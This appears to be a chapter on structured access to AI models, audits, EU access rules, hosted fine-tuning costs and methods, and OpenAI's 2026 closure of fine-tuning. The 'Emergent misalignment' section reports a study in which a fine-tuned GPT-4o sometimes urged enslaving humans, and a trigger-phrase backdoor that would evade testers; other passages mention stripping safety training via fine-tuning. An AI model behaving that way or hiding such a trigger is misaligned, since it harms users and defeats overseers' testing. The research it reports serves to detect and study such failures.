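Shevlane imagines a form of hosting in which a model could still be examined and changed. The provider could let customers fine-tune the model without giving them a copy, and vet their proposed changes on safety and ethical grounds. Before training on the insurer's sorted letters, the provider would check that they taught the model to sort letters and didn't teach it anything harmful.

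Shevlane suggests giving researchers special logins with deeper access than paying customers get. To study a model's internal calculations, a researcher could send the provider a program to run on the weights, and the provider would return the results. Providers could also offer checkpoints from earlier in training, so that outsiders could study how abilities develop. He leaves open how much a provider can reveal about a model's inner workings before somebody can rebuild the model.

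Many university laboratories can't afford to run a hosted service. Shevlane therefore proposes a shared hub, a kind of Hugging Face for structured access, which would host models from many developers. The hub's experts would decide who could use which capabilities, applying common standards and taking outside advice. A small laboratory would no longer have to choose between publishing its weights and keeping them private. But because the hub would control access to so many models, a customer it rejected might lose access to dozens of them at once.

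The research tools would also cost money. Another reader in the Alignment Forum discussion pointed out that good tools are hard to build and harder to make suitable for public use, and that organisations may be reluctant to share them.

### The objection that hosting centralizes power

Shevlane himself raises the objection that structured access gives AI companies too much power. They may make bad decisions about who gets which capabilities, especially when they profit from selling those capabilities, and nobody holds them to account. Solaiman adds that these companies are concentrated in Western countries, though people use their systems worldwide, and that they rarely employ the people AI harms most.

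Shevlane replies that open release doesn't distribute the kind of power critics have in mind. Borrowing a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, he argues that a person who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it as they please, but no power over how anyone else uses it. If democracy means making decisions about a technology collectively, open release can even undermine democracy, because a community can't enforce its decisions on people who have their own copies.

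This is a good argument against calling every download democratic. It is a weaker defence of hosting, because a hosted model's users have no vote either, and Shevlane accepts that only a wider system of governance could give them one. Hohfeld's scheme also includes immunity, which means that somebody else lacks the power to change your position. The insurer had immunity with its downloaded copy of BERT. An insurer that moves to an API gives it up without gaining a say in the provider's rules.

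Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, put more value on this freedom. They argue that the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable, in a technology through which people increasingly get information, as they do through social media. People who hold the weights can choose differently. They make these choices separately, not collectively, which still seems better than having one company decide on matters such as tone or religion. This arrangement is much less attractive when the choice is whether a model should help with weapons.

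Shevlane also doubts that wide access makes power more equal. Letting anyone buy handcuffs doesn't spread the power to arrest people, because only the police may use them. Similarly, an employee can't put the boss under AI surveillance. Many AI technologies probably help those who already have legal authority, data or money. He suggests that structured access could instead limit the powerful, for instance by refusing service to governments that want AI for political repression.

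The surveillance example is convincing, but it is weak support for hosting, because employers can buy hosted surveillance too and are better customers than their employees. A provider can refuse a repressive government only if it is willing to lose the sale, and the refusal works only if that government can't download something comparable. A general language model is also less like handcuffs than a surveillance system is, since a tenant can use it to answer a landlord's lawyer. Kapoor and colleagues expect open weights to increase competition among firms that build on models but not among the companies that supply chips and computing, so part of Shevlane's doubt remains. Shevlane calls the issue complex and says it needs much more discussion.

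His remaining reply is that companies need not make these decisions. Governments could set the rules and leave providers to enforce them, as shops enforce the minimum age for buying alcohol. Governments could also require providers to give outside researchers access, or independent bodies could set the standards. This would answer the objection better than the other replies, but only once someone puts it into practice. In 2022 it was a proposal, and OpenAI decided for itself which applications to allow.

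### The risk that open weights add

Structured access has costs, so its value depends on how much harm it prevents. Kapoor and colleagues ask about marginal risk, the danger that an open model adds to what people could already do with existing technology or closed models. They set out six steps for estimating it:

1. Name the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
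3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of added risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six can't establish on their own that open weights make society less safe, though the missing steps don't make them wrong. In two cases they worked through themselves, Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone can fine-tune an open image model on a particular person and existing defences are poor.

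The cybersecurity judgment dates from February 2024 and was based on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Downloadable models have become far more capable since, so the analysis would need repeating. The method holds up better because it compares an open model with a real API, including its faults, rather than with a perfectly guarded one. As Kapoor and colleagues note, other researchers had already removed the safety training from a hosted model by fine-tuning it through the provider's own service, the kind of modification that Shevlane expected providers to supervise.

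They admit that their framework covers only known dangers. Shevlane's case is strongest for unforeseen ones, because a provider can withdraw a hosted model when one appears.

### What outside researchers need

Shevlane hoped that better interfaces would recover some of the scientific benefits of open models. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) collected 66 papers on AI safety and recorded how each team had accessed the models it studied.

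| Research area | Own organisation's model | API | Downloadable model | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (making models behave as intended) | 11 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluation of abilities and safety | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Interpretability (explaining a model's workings) | 14 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Robustness to attacks and unusual inputs | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

None of the 19 alignment papers used an API. Most involved fine-tuning, often by methods no provider offered. The sample leans towards industry because Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five AI organisations and then added papers that cited them. However, of the 18 papers by academics, ten used downloadable models and only five relied on an API alone.

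Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven of them, all mainly at universities, said access largely determined which projects they took on. Downloadable models were often no substitute, because some abilities appeared only in the largest models. Missing information also caused problems. One researcher attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had never had that training. Researchers who only measured behaviour could still do plenty with text alone, though the API bills could be high for a university.

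They recommended separate "research APIs". These would return log-probabilities, keep old versions available, allow fine-tuning (with documentation of how it works), and offer families of models that differ in one respect, such as size. Trusted researchers would get deeper access, and a board independent of the company's own research could decide who qualified. Most of this would suit the insurer too, especially continued access to old versions.

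Bucknall and Trager take leaks seriously because even a model's size can give competitors a target to aim for, and people can cheaply improve a weak model by training it on a stronger one's answers. They would therefore give the most sensitive details only to researchers who promise not to share them, though this could prevent those researchers from publishing some of their results.

### Audits with and without the weights

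Auditing a system for safety or fairness may require deeper access than using it does. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who see only inputs and outputs can find failures but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every input. They also can't tell whether the model behaved well or a separate filter caught its mistakes. A developer that knows the test questions can fix those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, because the explanations often don't match how it reached them.

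Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by adjusting its answers to their politics. With text alone, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery. With access to the numbers inside the model, they can train a small classifier on them to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. This is better evidence than many conversations without flattery, though a classifier could also fail because it is poor, and Casper and colleagues call such methods imperfect.

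Auditors with the weights can also calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on downloadable models, then tried them on the hosted ones. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that safety training has only hidden. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have what they call "outside-the-box" access to training data, code and internal test results, because these help to trace a fault to its cause.

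*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that text-only testing is the minimum for any informative audit. Such testing is easy to repeat, works on any kind of model, and shows how the system behaves. To find out whether the insurer's letter-sorter treats foreign names worse, an auditor could change the names on a thousand letters and compare the results without needing the weights. The two papers are compatible, because text-only testing is enough to show that this sorter discriminates but not that a powerful model has no dangerous abilities.

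Companies can give auditors deeper access without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues describe an interface that lets auditors run any analysis without being able to copy the model, much like Shevlane's idea of sending in a program. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock model first. For full access, they could work in a secure room at the company, much as more than 300 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work at nuclear sites. Financial auditors already get access to secrets under confidentiality agreements and rules against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues doubt that AI companies will offer this much access unless the law requires it.

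### What providers offer, and what Europe requires

A year after Bucknall and Trager's report, researchers were still asking for basic access and protections. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) called for stable model versions, legal protection for good-faith testing and fast appeals for researchers whose accounts a provider suspends. It also asked policymakers to create an access programme under an independent mediator, much as Shevlane had suggested.

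Since then, providers have mostly added programmes of their own. OpenAI was already subsidising researchers' use of its API in 2023. By 2026, outside organisations could apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber or Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for security work that the ordinary safeguards might block. Outside evaluators still typically get limited access, information and time. *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap between a laboratory's staff and everyone else may widen, leaving outside safety researchers without the AI labour that insiders can use. *Developing a framework for secure third-party access to frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, April 2026) urges that security concerns should not get in the way of safety-critical evaluation.

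The European Union has gone furthest in turning such requests into rules. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that it is adequate for this. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers models that could pose risks to society as a whole. Companies that sign it promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to:

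- the most capable version on the market
- the model's written reasoning, where it exists
- the version with the fewest safety measures.

Companies can give evaluators access through an API, on their own premises or hardware, or by publishing the weights. They promise not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. They normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. For formal evaluations before release, outside teams should get whatever access the work needs, including access to the model's internal calculations where appropriate, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. A company can skip much of this if its model is no riskier than one already judged safe. It can also go without outside evaluators before release if it has searched properly and found none qualified.

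The code also lists API access for vetted users as an example of a safety measure, so Shevlane's idea now has official standing in Europe. It exempts a model from the security commitments if a more capable model is available to download. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about GPT-2 after others had rebuilt it.

Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the Commission can compel providers to give it access to general-purpose models so that it, or independent experts it appoints, can evaluate them. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out the details two weeks earlier. The Commission can demand access to an API, the source code, the weights, or everything the provider's own employees can reach, including the ability to change the system's state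 while it runs. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market while it investigates.

That is about as much access as Casper and colleagues wanted, and it partly bears out Shevlane's prediction that governments could take some decisions away from the companies. However, only the regulator and the experts it appoints get this access. A university group can rely only on the voluntary code, and must still apply to the provider under criteria that the provider writes. The insurer gains even less, because although a firm that builds on another company's model may be able to complain to the Commission that a provider has broken the AI Act, a provider probably doesn't break the Act by rejecting the insurer's application or changing the list of permitted uses.

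## Hosted fine-tuning, from its opening in 2021 to OpenAI's withdrawal

On 14 December 2021 OpenAI opened GPT-3 fine-tuning to every customer of its API. Customers who could previously only prompt the model could now have its weights changed, although OpenAI kept both the original and the modified weights. This was close to the supervised modification that Shevlane proposed.

Rachel Lim, the OpenAI engineer who led the project, said in AIwire's *GPT-3 Made Better* (2021) that people had been "clamoring" for fine-tuning. Many firms could build an impressive demonstration with prompts but couldn't make it reliable enough to sell. Lim said that for some of them, the difference between 85 and 95 percent accuracy determined whether anyone would pay.

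OpenAI's *Customizing GPT‑3 for your application* (2021) gives results from several early customers. Keeper Tax, which looks for tax write-offs in freelancers' financial records, added about 500 training examples a week and raised its accuracy from 85 to 93 percent. Viable, which summarises customer feedback, raised its accuracy from 66 to 90 percent. OpenAI chose these cases and gave few details of the tests, but the results agree with what Lu and colleagues had found when they compared fine-tuning with prompting.

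### From a file of letters to a private model

OpenAI's later customer guides describe the whole procedure. For the insurer, it would go like this.

1. Put the sorted letters in a file, one per line, each with the text the model will receive and the answer it should give. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. Keep some letters out of the file for testing.
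2. Upload the file, choose a base model and start a training job.
3. Wait while OpenAI's software screens the examples for unsafe content. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI used its ordinary moderation filter and a second one built on GPT-4.
4. OpenAI trains the model on its own machines, which takes minutes or hours. In the guide's sample job, ten passes through a tiny file took about 15 minutes. OpenAI saves a version after every pass and keeps the last three, in case the model starts memorising the letters instead of learning from them.
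5. OpenAI tests the result in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and instructions for illegal acts. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category was the problem.
6. The insurer receives a private model name beginning with "ft:" and puts it in its requests in place of the ordinary name.

OpenAI calls the saved versions checkpoints, but the insurer can only send text to them. It can't download them, look inside them or run them anywhere else.

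One of the 13 categories covers text that depicts death, violence or injury, as an insurer's letters often do. A model that sorts the letters by answering with one of three words should have no trouble. A model trained to summarise assault claims might need more care, and the insurer would have to work out from OpenAI's category names what to change.

### From GPT-3 to o4-mini

OpenAI didn't open each new model to fine-tuning immediately. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached the API in March 2023, but customers could only prompt it until OpenAI allowed fine-tuning in August. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* reported that a fine-tuned version could match or beat ordinary GPT-4 on some narrow tasks. Businesses in the private test had used fine-tuning to make answers shorter, keep to a format such as computer-readable data, or write in the tone of their brand.

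OpenAI confirmed in the same announcement that it would turn off the original GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024. Customers who had tuned one of them had to train a replacement on a newer base model. An insurer could have spent two years improving its letter sorter, and would then have had to train a new one from its file of letters.

By April 2024 thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). The job site Indeed had tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain why a vacancy suited a particular person. Tuning shortened its prompts by 80 percent, and Indeed went from sending under a million such messages a month to about 20 million. For customers with more data, OpenAI's staff would help with the training or build a model for them. They trained one for Harvey, a legal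 software company, on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of case law. Lawyers preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97 percent of the time. OpenAI predicted that the great majority of organisations would eventually have customised models.

In August, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) announced that customers could train what was then one of the company's best models. Anthropic had started more cautiously the month before, letting customers tune Claude 3 Haiku, its smallest model, and only through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models. Anthropic wrote that in a test of sorting comments on an internet forum, tuning raised accuracy from 81.5 to 99.6 percent and cut the tokens per query by 85 percent. This is about the closest published result to sorting claims letters, although Anthropic was advertising the service.

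In May 2025 OpenAI began offering reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1* reports that OpenAI had first tried this method in a research programme in December 2024. Customers could also fine-tune the small GPT-4.1 nano on example answers. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August but never let ordinary customers fine-tune it.

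### LoRA adapters

Hosting a separate 350-gigabyte copy of GPT-3 for every customer would have been very expensive. In *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), most of them at Microsoft, proposed a way to avoid this expense.

Most of a transformer's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The tuned model then uses

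W + BA

in place of W. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small, often between 4 and 64. B starts out full of zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before until training begins to change it. (In practice the product also gets a fixed scaling factor.)

GPT-3's attention matrices, which help the model relate one piece of text to another, have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million weights each. With a rank of 4, B and A have 49,152 weights each, so LoRA trains 98,304 weights in place of 151 million. Hu and colleagues applied this to two matrices in each of GPT-3's 96 layers:

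98,304 × 2 × 96 = 18.9 million weights

The adapter has about one weight for every 9,300 in the full model. At two bytes per weight, it takes up 38 megabytes, so an insurer's whole adaptation of GPT-3 would fit in one or two emails.

Training also needs less memory, because the program tracks adjustments only for the adapter. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced memory use from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. LoRA was about as accurate as full fine-tuning on a task of turning questions into database queries, scoring 73.4 or 74.0 percent, depending on the adapter's size, compared with 73.8 percent for full fine-tuning.

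The greatest benefit to a provider comes when it serves the models. For an input x, the tuned layer calculates

(W + BA)x = Wx + B(Ax)

The first term uses the same W for every customer. If requests from 30 customers arrive together, the processors can read W once, apply it to all 30, and then add each customer's small correction. At 38 megabytes each, the 30 adapters add about 1.1 gigabytes of reading to the model's 350. The insurer and the game company can therefore have different models and still share most of the computation. The provider also doesn't need to reserve nine processors for the insurer between letters, since it can load the insurer's adapter when a request comes in.

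OpenAI's customer guides don't give its training method, but Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud, says in its documentation that it fine-tunes them with LoRA. Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found that full fine-tuning learned more from large collections of code and mathematics, while LoRA preserved more of what the model could already do. LoRA's weaker learning would probably not matter for an insurer with 3,000 letters and three categories.

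An adapter works only with its base model. B and A are corrections to one particular W, so the provider can't attach them to the next model. Even if OpenAI had given the insurer the 38-megabyte adapter, the insurer couldn't have used it without the base model.

### Reinforcement fine-tuning

For some tasks, grading an answer is easier than writing a perfect one. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer supplies questions and a grader, a program that scores each answer. OpenAI's computers generate several answers to each question with the model, score them with the grader, and use the scores to train the model by reinforcement learning.

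OpenAI's example is a model that answers security questionnaires using a company's written policy. Half the score depends on whether the model chose correctly between "yes", "no" and "needs review", which a simple text comparison can check. The other half comes from another language model, which grades the explanation from 0 to 1.

The insurer could do something similar by giving half a point for the clerk's priority and half for naming the hazard that the clerk noted. Suppose the model answers the same letter four times and scores 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.5. In a simple version of the method, the training program subtracts the average from each score, which leaves +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. It then changes the weights in proportion to

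Σ (score − average) × ∇ log p(answer)

where p(answer) is the probability the model gave to that answer, and ∇ is the direction in which to move the weights to raise it. The first answer becomes likelier and the last less likely.

If all four answers had scored 0, every difference would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the letter. This is why OpenAI tells customers that a model can't improve this way if it always fails or always succeeds at a task. OpenAI also advises against tasks where a lucky guess earns full marks. With three priorities, a guess is right a third of the time, so asking for the hazard as well makes the score more informative. A grader that only checks whether the clerk's hazard appears somewhere in the answer would reward a model for listing as many hazards as possible.

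Experts have to agree on the answers, because otherwise the model trains on noise. The insurer could test this beforehand by having two clerks sort the same hundred letters.

OpenAI's *How billing works for the RFT API* lists a price of $100 per hour of core training, plus the tokens used by any grading model. According to VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini*, OpenAI limited the service to organisations whose identity it had verified and halved the price for those that shared their training data. Greenblatt (2025), in *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, found the service reasonably cheap and well documented. Customers could write graders as ordinary Python programs and could further train a model that had already undergone reinforcement fine-tuning.

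This gave customers more control over what the model learned than sorted letters did, because they could reward anything they could score. OpenAI still chose the training algorithm, screened the data and kept the weights.

### How much shorter must the prompt be?

Tuned models cost more to use. In August 2023 OpenAI charged eight times as much for a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo as for the ordinary model. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) lists the ordinary model's prices.

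| Price per 1,000 tokens | Ordinary GPT-3.5 Turbo | Tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Text going in | $0.0015 | $0.012 |
| Text coming out | $0.002 | $0.016 |
| Training | none | $0.008 |

A tuned model could still be cheaper to use because it needed shorter prompts. OpenAI wrote that early testers had cut their prompts by up to 90 percent, since the model had already learned the instructions in training.

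Suppose the insurer's instructions and examples take 1,800 tokens and an average letter takes 200. The ordinary model reads 2,000 tokens per letter. The tuned model costs eight times as much per token, so it can read only 250 tokens for the same money. The letter takes up 200 of these, so the instructions and examples have to shrink from 1,800 tokens to 50, a cut of 97 percent.

| Model and prompt | Tokens read per letter | Cost of reading 1,000 letters |
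|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full instructions | 2,000 | $3.00 |
| Tuned, instructions cut by 90 percent | 380 | $4.56 |
| Tuned, instructions cut to 50 tokens | 250 | $3.00 |
| Tuned, letter only | 200 | $2.40 |

(One-word answers would add less than two cents per thousand letters.)

In general, if P is the length of the old instructions, p the length of the new ones and L the length of the letter, the tuned model is cheaper to use when

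p + L < (P + L) / 8

Even if the tuned model needs no instructions, this requires P to be more than seven times L. A 400-word accident description takes about 530 tokens, so the old instructions would have to exceed 3,700. Together they would not fit in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could hold only about 4,000 tokens, so tuning the standard model could not have saved the insurer money on descriptions that long.

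Three training passes through 3,000 letters use 1.8 million tokens and cost $14.40. If the insurer could drop its instructions completely, it would save 60 cents per thousand letters and recover the training cost after 24,000 letters, or 48 days at 500 a day. The clerks' and programmers' time would cost far more than the training.

The calculation changes a lot if the ordinary GPT-3.5 Turbo wasn't good enough. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens, so reading the same thousand letters with full instructions would have cost $60. A tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo that sorted them as well would have cost $4.56. Many customers probably tuned small models for this saving. Shorter prompts also brought faster answers.

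By August 2024 OpenAI charged 1.5 times as much for a tuned GPT-4o as for the untuned version. The insurer could then break even by shortening its 2,000 tokens to 1,333. OpenAI didn't explain the smaller surcharge, but one would expect it if adapters let customers share the same base weights.

From October 2024 OpenAI stored the calculations for the opening part of a prompt and charged less when a later prompt began the same way. The discount was 50% at first. By 25 August 2026, ChangeRadar, a website that tracks AI prices, listed GPT-5.5 at $5.00 per million tokens of new input and $0.50 per million tokens of stored input. The insurer uses the same instructions every time, so if it puts them before the letter, it pays full price only for the letter.

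For a thousand letters, the 1,800 tokens of stored instructions cost $0.90 and the 200 tokens of each letter cost another $1.00, for a total of $1.90. Without the discount, the total would be $10.00. The insurer gets the same 90 percent saving on its instructions that the early testers got from fine-tuning, without training or rewriting anything.

If OpenAI had offered a tuned GPT-5.5 at GPT-4o's surcharge, reading the letters without instructions would have cost $1.50 per thousand. Fine-tuning would then have saved the insurer 40 cents per thousand letters, compared with $8.50 without stored prompts. The discount for stored prompts lasts only until the stored calculations expire, and a change near the start of the prompt makes the provider redo everything after it. The discount also doesn't cover the model's output, so if GPT-5.5 writes 100 tokens of reasoning about each letter, that adds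 $3.00 per thousand letters. Even so, for most customers, saving money on instructions was no longer a good reason to train a model.

### Emergent misalignment

A provider that fine-tunes models for customers also takes on a risk, because it runs each tuned model on its own computers and under its own name, but the customer chose what to teach it. Tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests and change its behaviour in ways that the training examples don't obviously suggest.

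For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues used OpenAI's hosted service to tune GPT-4o on 6,000 short programming exercises. In each, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning it. Nothing in the data concerned people, politics or AI. The tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected, but when the team asked it about other subjects, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or praised tyrants.

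To measure this, the team asked the model eight open-ended questions many times each, including what it would do as ruler of the world. A second copy of GPT-4o scored each answer on how well it fitted with human values and whether it made sense, and the team discarded the incoherent answers.

| Training given to GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|
| None | 0 percent |
| Insecure code | 20 percent |
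| Secure code for similar requests | Close to 0 |
| Insecure code that the user requested for a security class | Close to 0 |

In the last case the assistant's code was the same and only the user's request had changed, so insecure code alone doesn't cause the effect. Plausibly, the model learns what kind of assistant would plant a flaw and keep quiet about it, and then acts like that assistant elsewhere. Betley and colleagues had no full explanation.

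The researchers had chosen the eight questions partly because those questions brought out the behaviour. On a wider set, fixed before testing, the rate was about 6 percent. The effect also varied between models: an open-weight coding model from the Qwen family gave misaligned answers to the main questions about 5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o mini hardly changed. The 20 percent figure therefore comes from one susceptible model on questions that favoured the effect, though it is still alarming for a product that should score zero.

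In another version the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. That model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1 percent of the time otherwise. An outside tester who didn't know the phrase would almost certainly have passed it.

These results show a gap in the kind of screening OpenAI used. A filter for hateful or dangerous text would flag little in 6,000 pieces of faulty code, and the team's data evidently got through. Testing the finished model is a better defence, but standard tests can miss behaviour that depends on context. No provider could have had people examine each of the hundreds of thousands of tuned models.

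The damage seems reversible. OpenAI researchers (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. They also traced much of the effect to a pattern inside the model that they associated with toxic characters in its original training text. A provider might be able to watch for that pattern, but a customer with only API access could not.

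An insurer has little reason to worry about training a model on honestly sorted letters, but training one to write misleading rejections of valid claims would create risks beyond lawsuits.

### The 2026 withdrawal

OpenAI told developers on 7 May 2026 that it was closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. It later announced when it would retire the main models that customers had tuned.

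| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can't begin |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days can't train another |
| 14 October 2026 | OpenAI announces the retirement of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer start training |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions shut down, with every model tuned on them |

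The July date was already part of the May plan, so customers had no new decision to react to. A customer posting in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* on OpenAI's forum quoted the email's timetable and complained that the closure weakened OpenAI's main appeal.

OpenAI promised to keep tuned models running until their base models were "deprecated". This confused some customers, because OpenAI otherwise uses the term for models that it still serves but has scheduled for shutdown. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a user explained that OpenAI meant the shutdown itself. OpenAI's current timetable confirms this, since tuned models follow the same schedule as their base models.

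Customers who fine-tune a model in the last months before training ends will have little time to use it before OpenAI retires it. An insurer that tunes GPT-4.1 on 5 January 2027, for example, can use the result for about nine days. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, which the insurer can prompt but not fine-tune. OpenAI may let some customers keep running a retired model on dedicated machines, but they have to arrange this with its sales team.

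The insurer keeps its sorted letters. It can paste the most useful ones into a prompt and use the rest to check whether GPT-6 Luna sorts as well as the old model did. It will also have to describe in words any distinctions that the old model learned from thousands of examples but that no one ever wrote down.

### Why OpenAI stopped

According to the email quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), OpenAI made the decision because newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and fewer uses needed tuning. Sawers wrote the article for Tessl, a company that sells tools for managing the instructions and checks around coding models, so this explanation suited his publisher. But customers discussing the notice on OpenAI's forum, in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning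 API and platform*, also mentioned GPT-5.5's ability to follow instructions, which is consistent with the quotation.

OpenAI's explanation has considerable support. In 2023 businesses fine-tuned models to keep to a format, stay brief or answer in German, and a 2026 model does all of these when prompted to. Stored prompts also removed most of the savings from fine-tuning. Agrawal and colleagues' results with GEPA support the explanation too, at least for one small model. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant quoted by Sawers, thinks fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives, for both providers and users.

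However, OpenAI was partly responsible for the decline it described. By May 2026, according to a customer in the same forum discussion, people could train only GPT-4.1 models on example answers and only o4-mini with a grader. Both dated from April 2025, and o4-mini already had a shutdown date. Many customers would sensibly have chosen to prompt a new model rather than tune an old one, but that is little evidence of whether they would have paid to tune GPT-5.5.

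Some customers also disagreed that prompts were enough. One used a tuned GPT-4.1 to write fictional characters and reported that neither prompts nor retrieved documents gave the characters consistent personalities. Training on thousands of lines of dialogue may convey a manner of speaking better than describing it in a prompt. The insurer has a similar problem with the tone of its letters to bereaved claimants.

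A forum user suspected that OpenAI was short of processors and might bring fine-tuning back once its new data centres opened. This is plausible, because every tuned model obliges the provider to keep its base model running, and processors serving GPT-4.1 to a shrinking group of customers can't be used for GPT-6. OpenAI will shut down the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models eight days after it stops all new training, which would free that hardware. But there is little direct evidence of a shortage. OpenAI's *Increased latency on fine-tuning jobs* (2025) records that high demand slowed training in September 2025, and that OpenAI added capacity and fixed the problem within a day. The incident shows that customers still wanted to train models and that OpenAI could find the computing power when it chose to.

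OpenAI was also closing other developer products. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company announced on 3 June that it would end its platform for testing models, and it scheduled its tool for building agents and its store of reusable prompts to close on the same day in November. A company that is closing little-used services may drop one that still works and earns money, because its engineers have to maintain it for every new model.

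Safety could also have contributed. Undoing the safeguards on a model like GPT-5.5 would be more dangerous than undoing those on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and emergent misalignment had shown how hard it is to judge a training file by reading it. But the email, as Sawers quotes it, doesn't mention safety, and OpenAI let active customers keep training the older models for another eight months.

OpenAI's stated reason is probably true of most customers and explains the fall in demand, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI turned away customers who still wanted to pay. The most likely reason for that seems to be the cost of maintaining old models and an extra service, including the scarce processors needed to run them. OpenAI hasn't published the usage figures that would settle the question.

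Sawers also reports a somewhat different account from Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems. Voss said that a few firms with their own machine-learning teams, such as the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, were training models more than ever, while everyone else had moved the work into prompts, tools and tests. If Voss is right, OpenAI's service suited neither group, because the specialists wanted more control than it gave them and the others no longer wanted to train models.

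Sawers adds, not quite accurately, that OpenAI was doing what Jeremy Howard, who created ULMFiT with Ruder, had recommended in 2023. Howard had said that nobody knew how to fine-tune language models properly, but he wanted people to continue the pretraining instead, which OpenAI's ordinary customers can't do either.

### Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic

Unlike OpenAI, Microsoft extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers early in 2026. It gave new customers until 31 March to sign up and advertised that from April it would be the only company to offer this training. It wrote that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions of these models. In 2025 it had also promised to keep tuned models running for a time after their base models were retired. In April 2026, three weeks before OpenAI's notice, Microsoft (2026) was making reinforcement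 fine-tuning of o4-mini available in more regions.

The Microsoft guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* even lists GPT-5, in a private preview open only to some customers. Training a GPT-5-class model was therefore technically possible, and at least one company thought it worth selling. This counts against any claim that newer models can't benefit from tuning. An insurer's options for tuning the same OpenAI model could also depend on which company it had a contract with.

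Google had already made a smaller withdrawal. In May 2025 it retired the last model that developers could tune through its simpler Gemini API and directed them to Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses. According to Sawers, Vertex AI customers could still train Gemini models on their own examples a year later.

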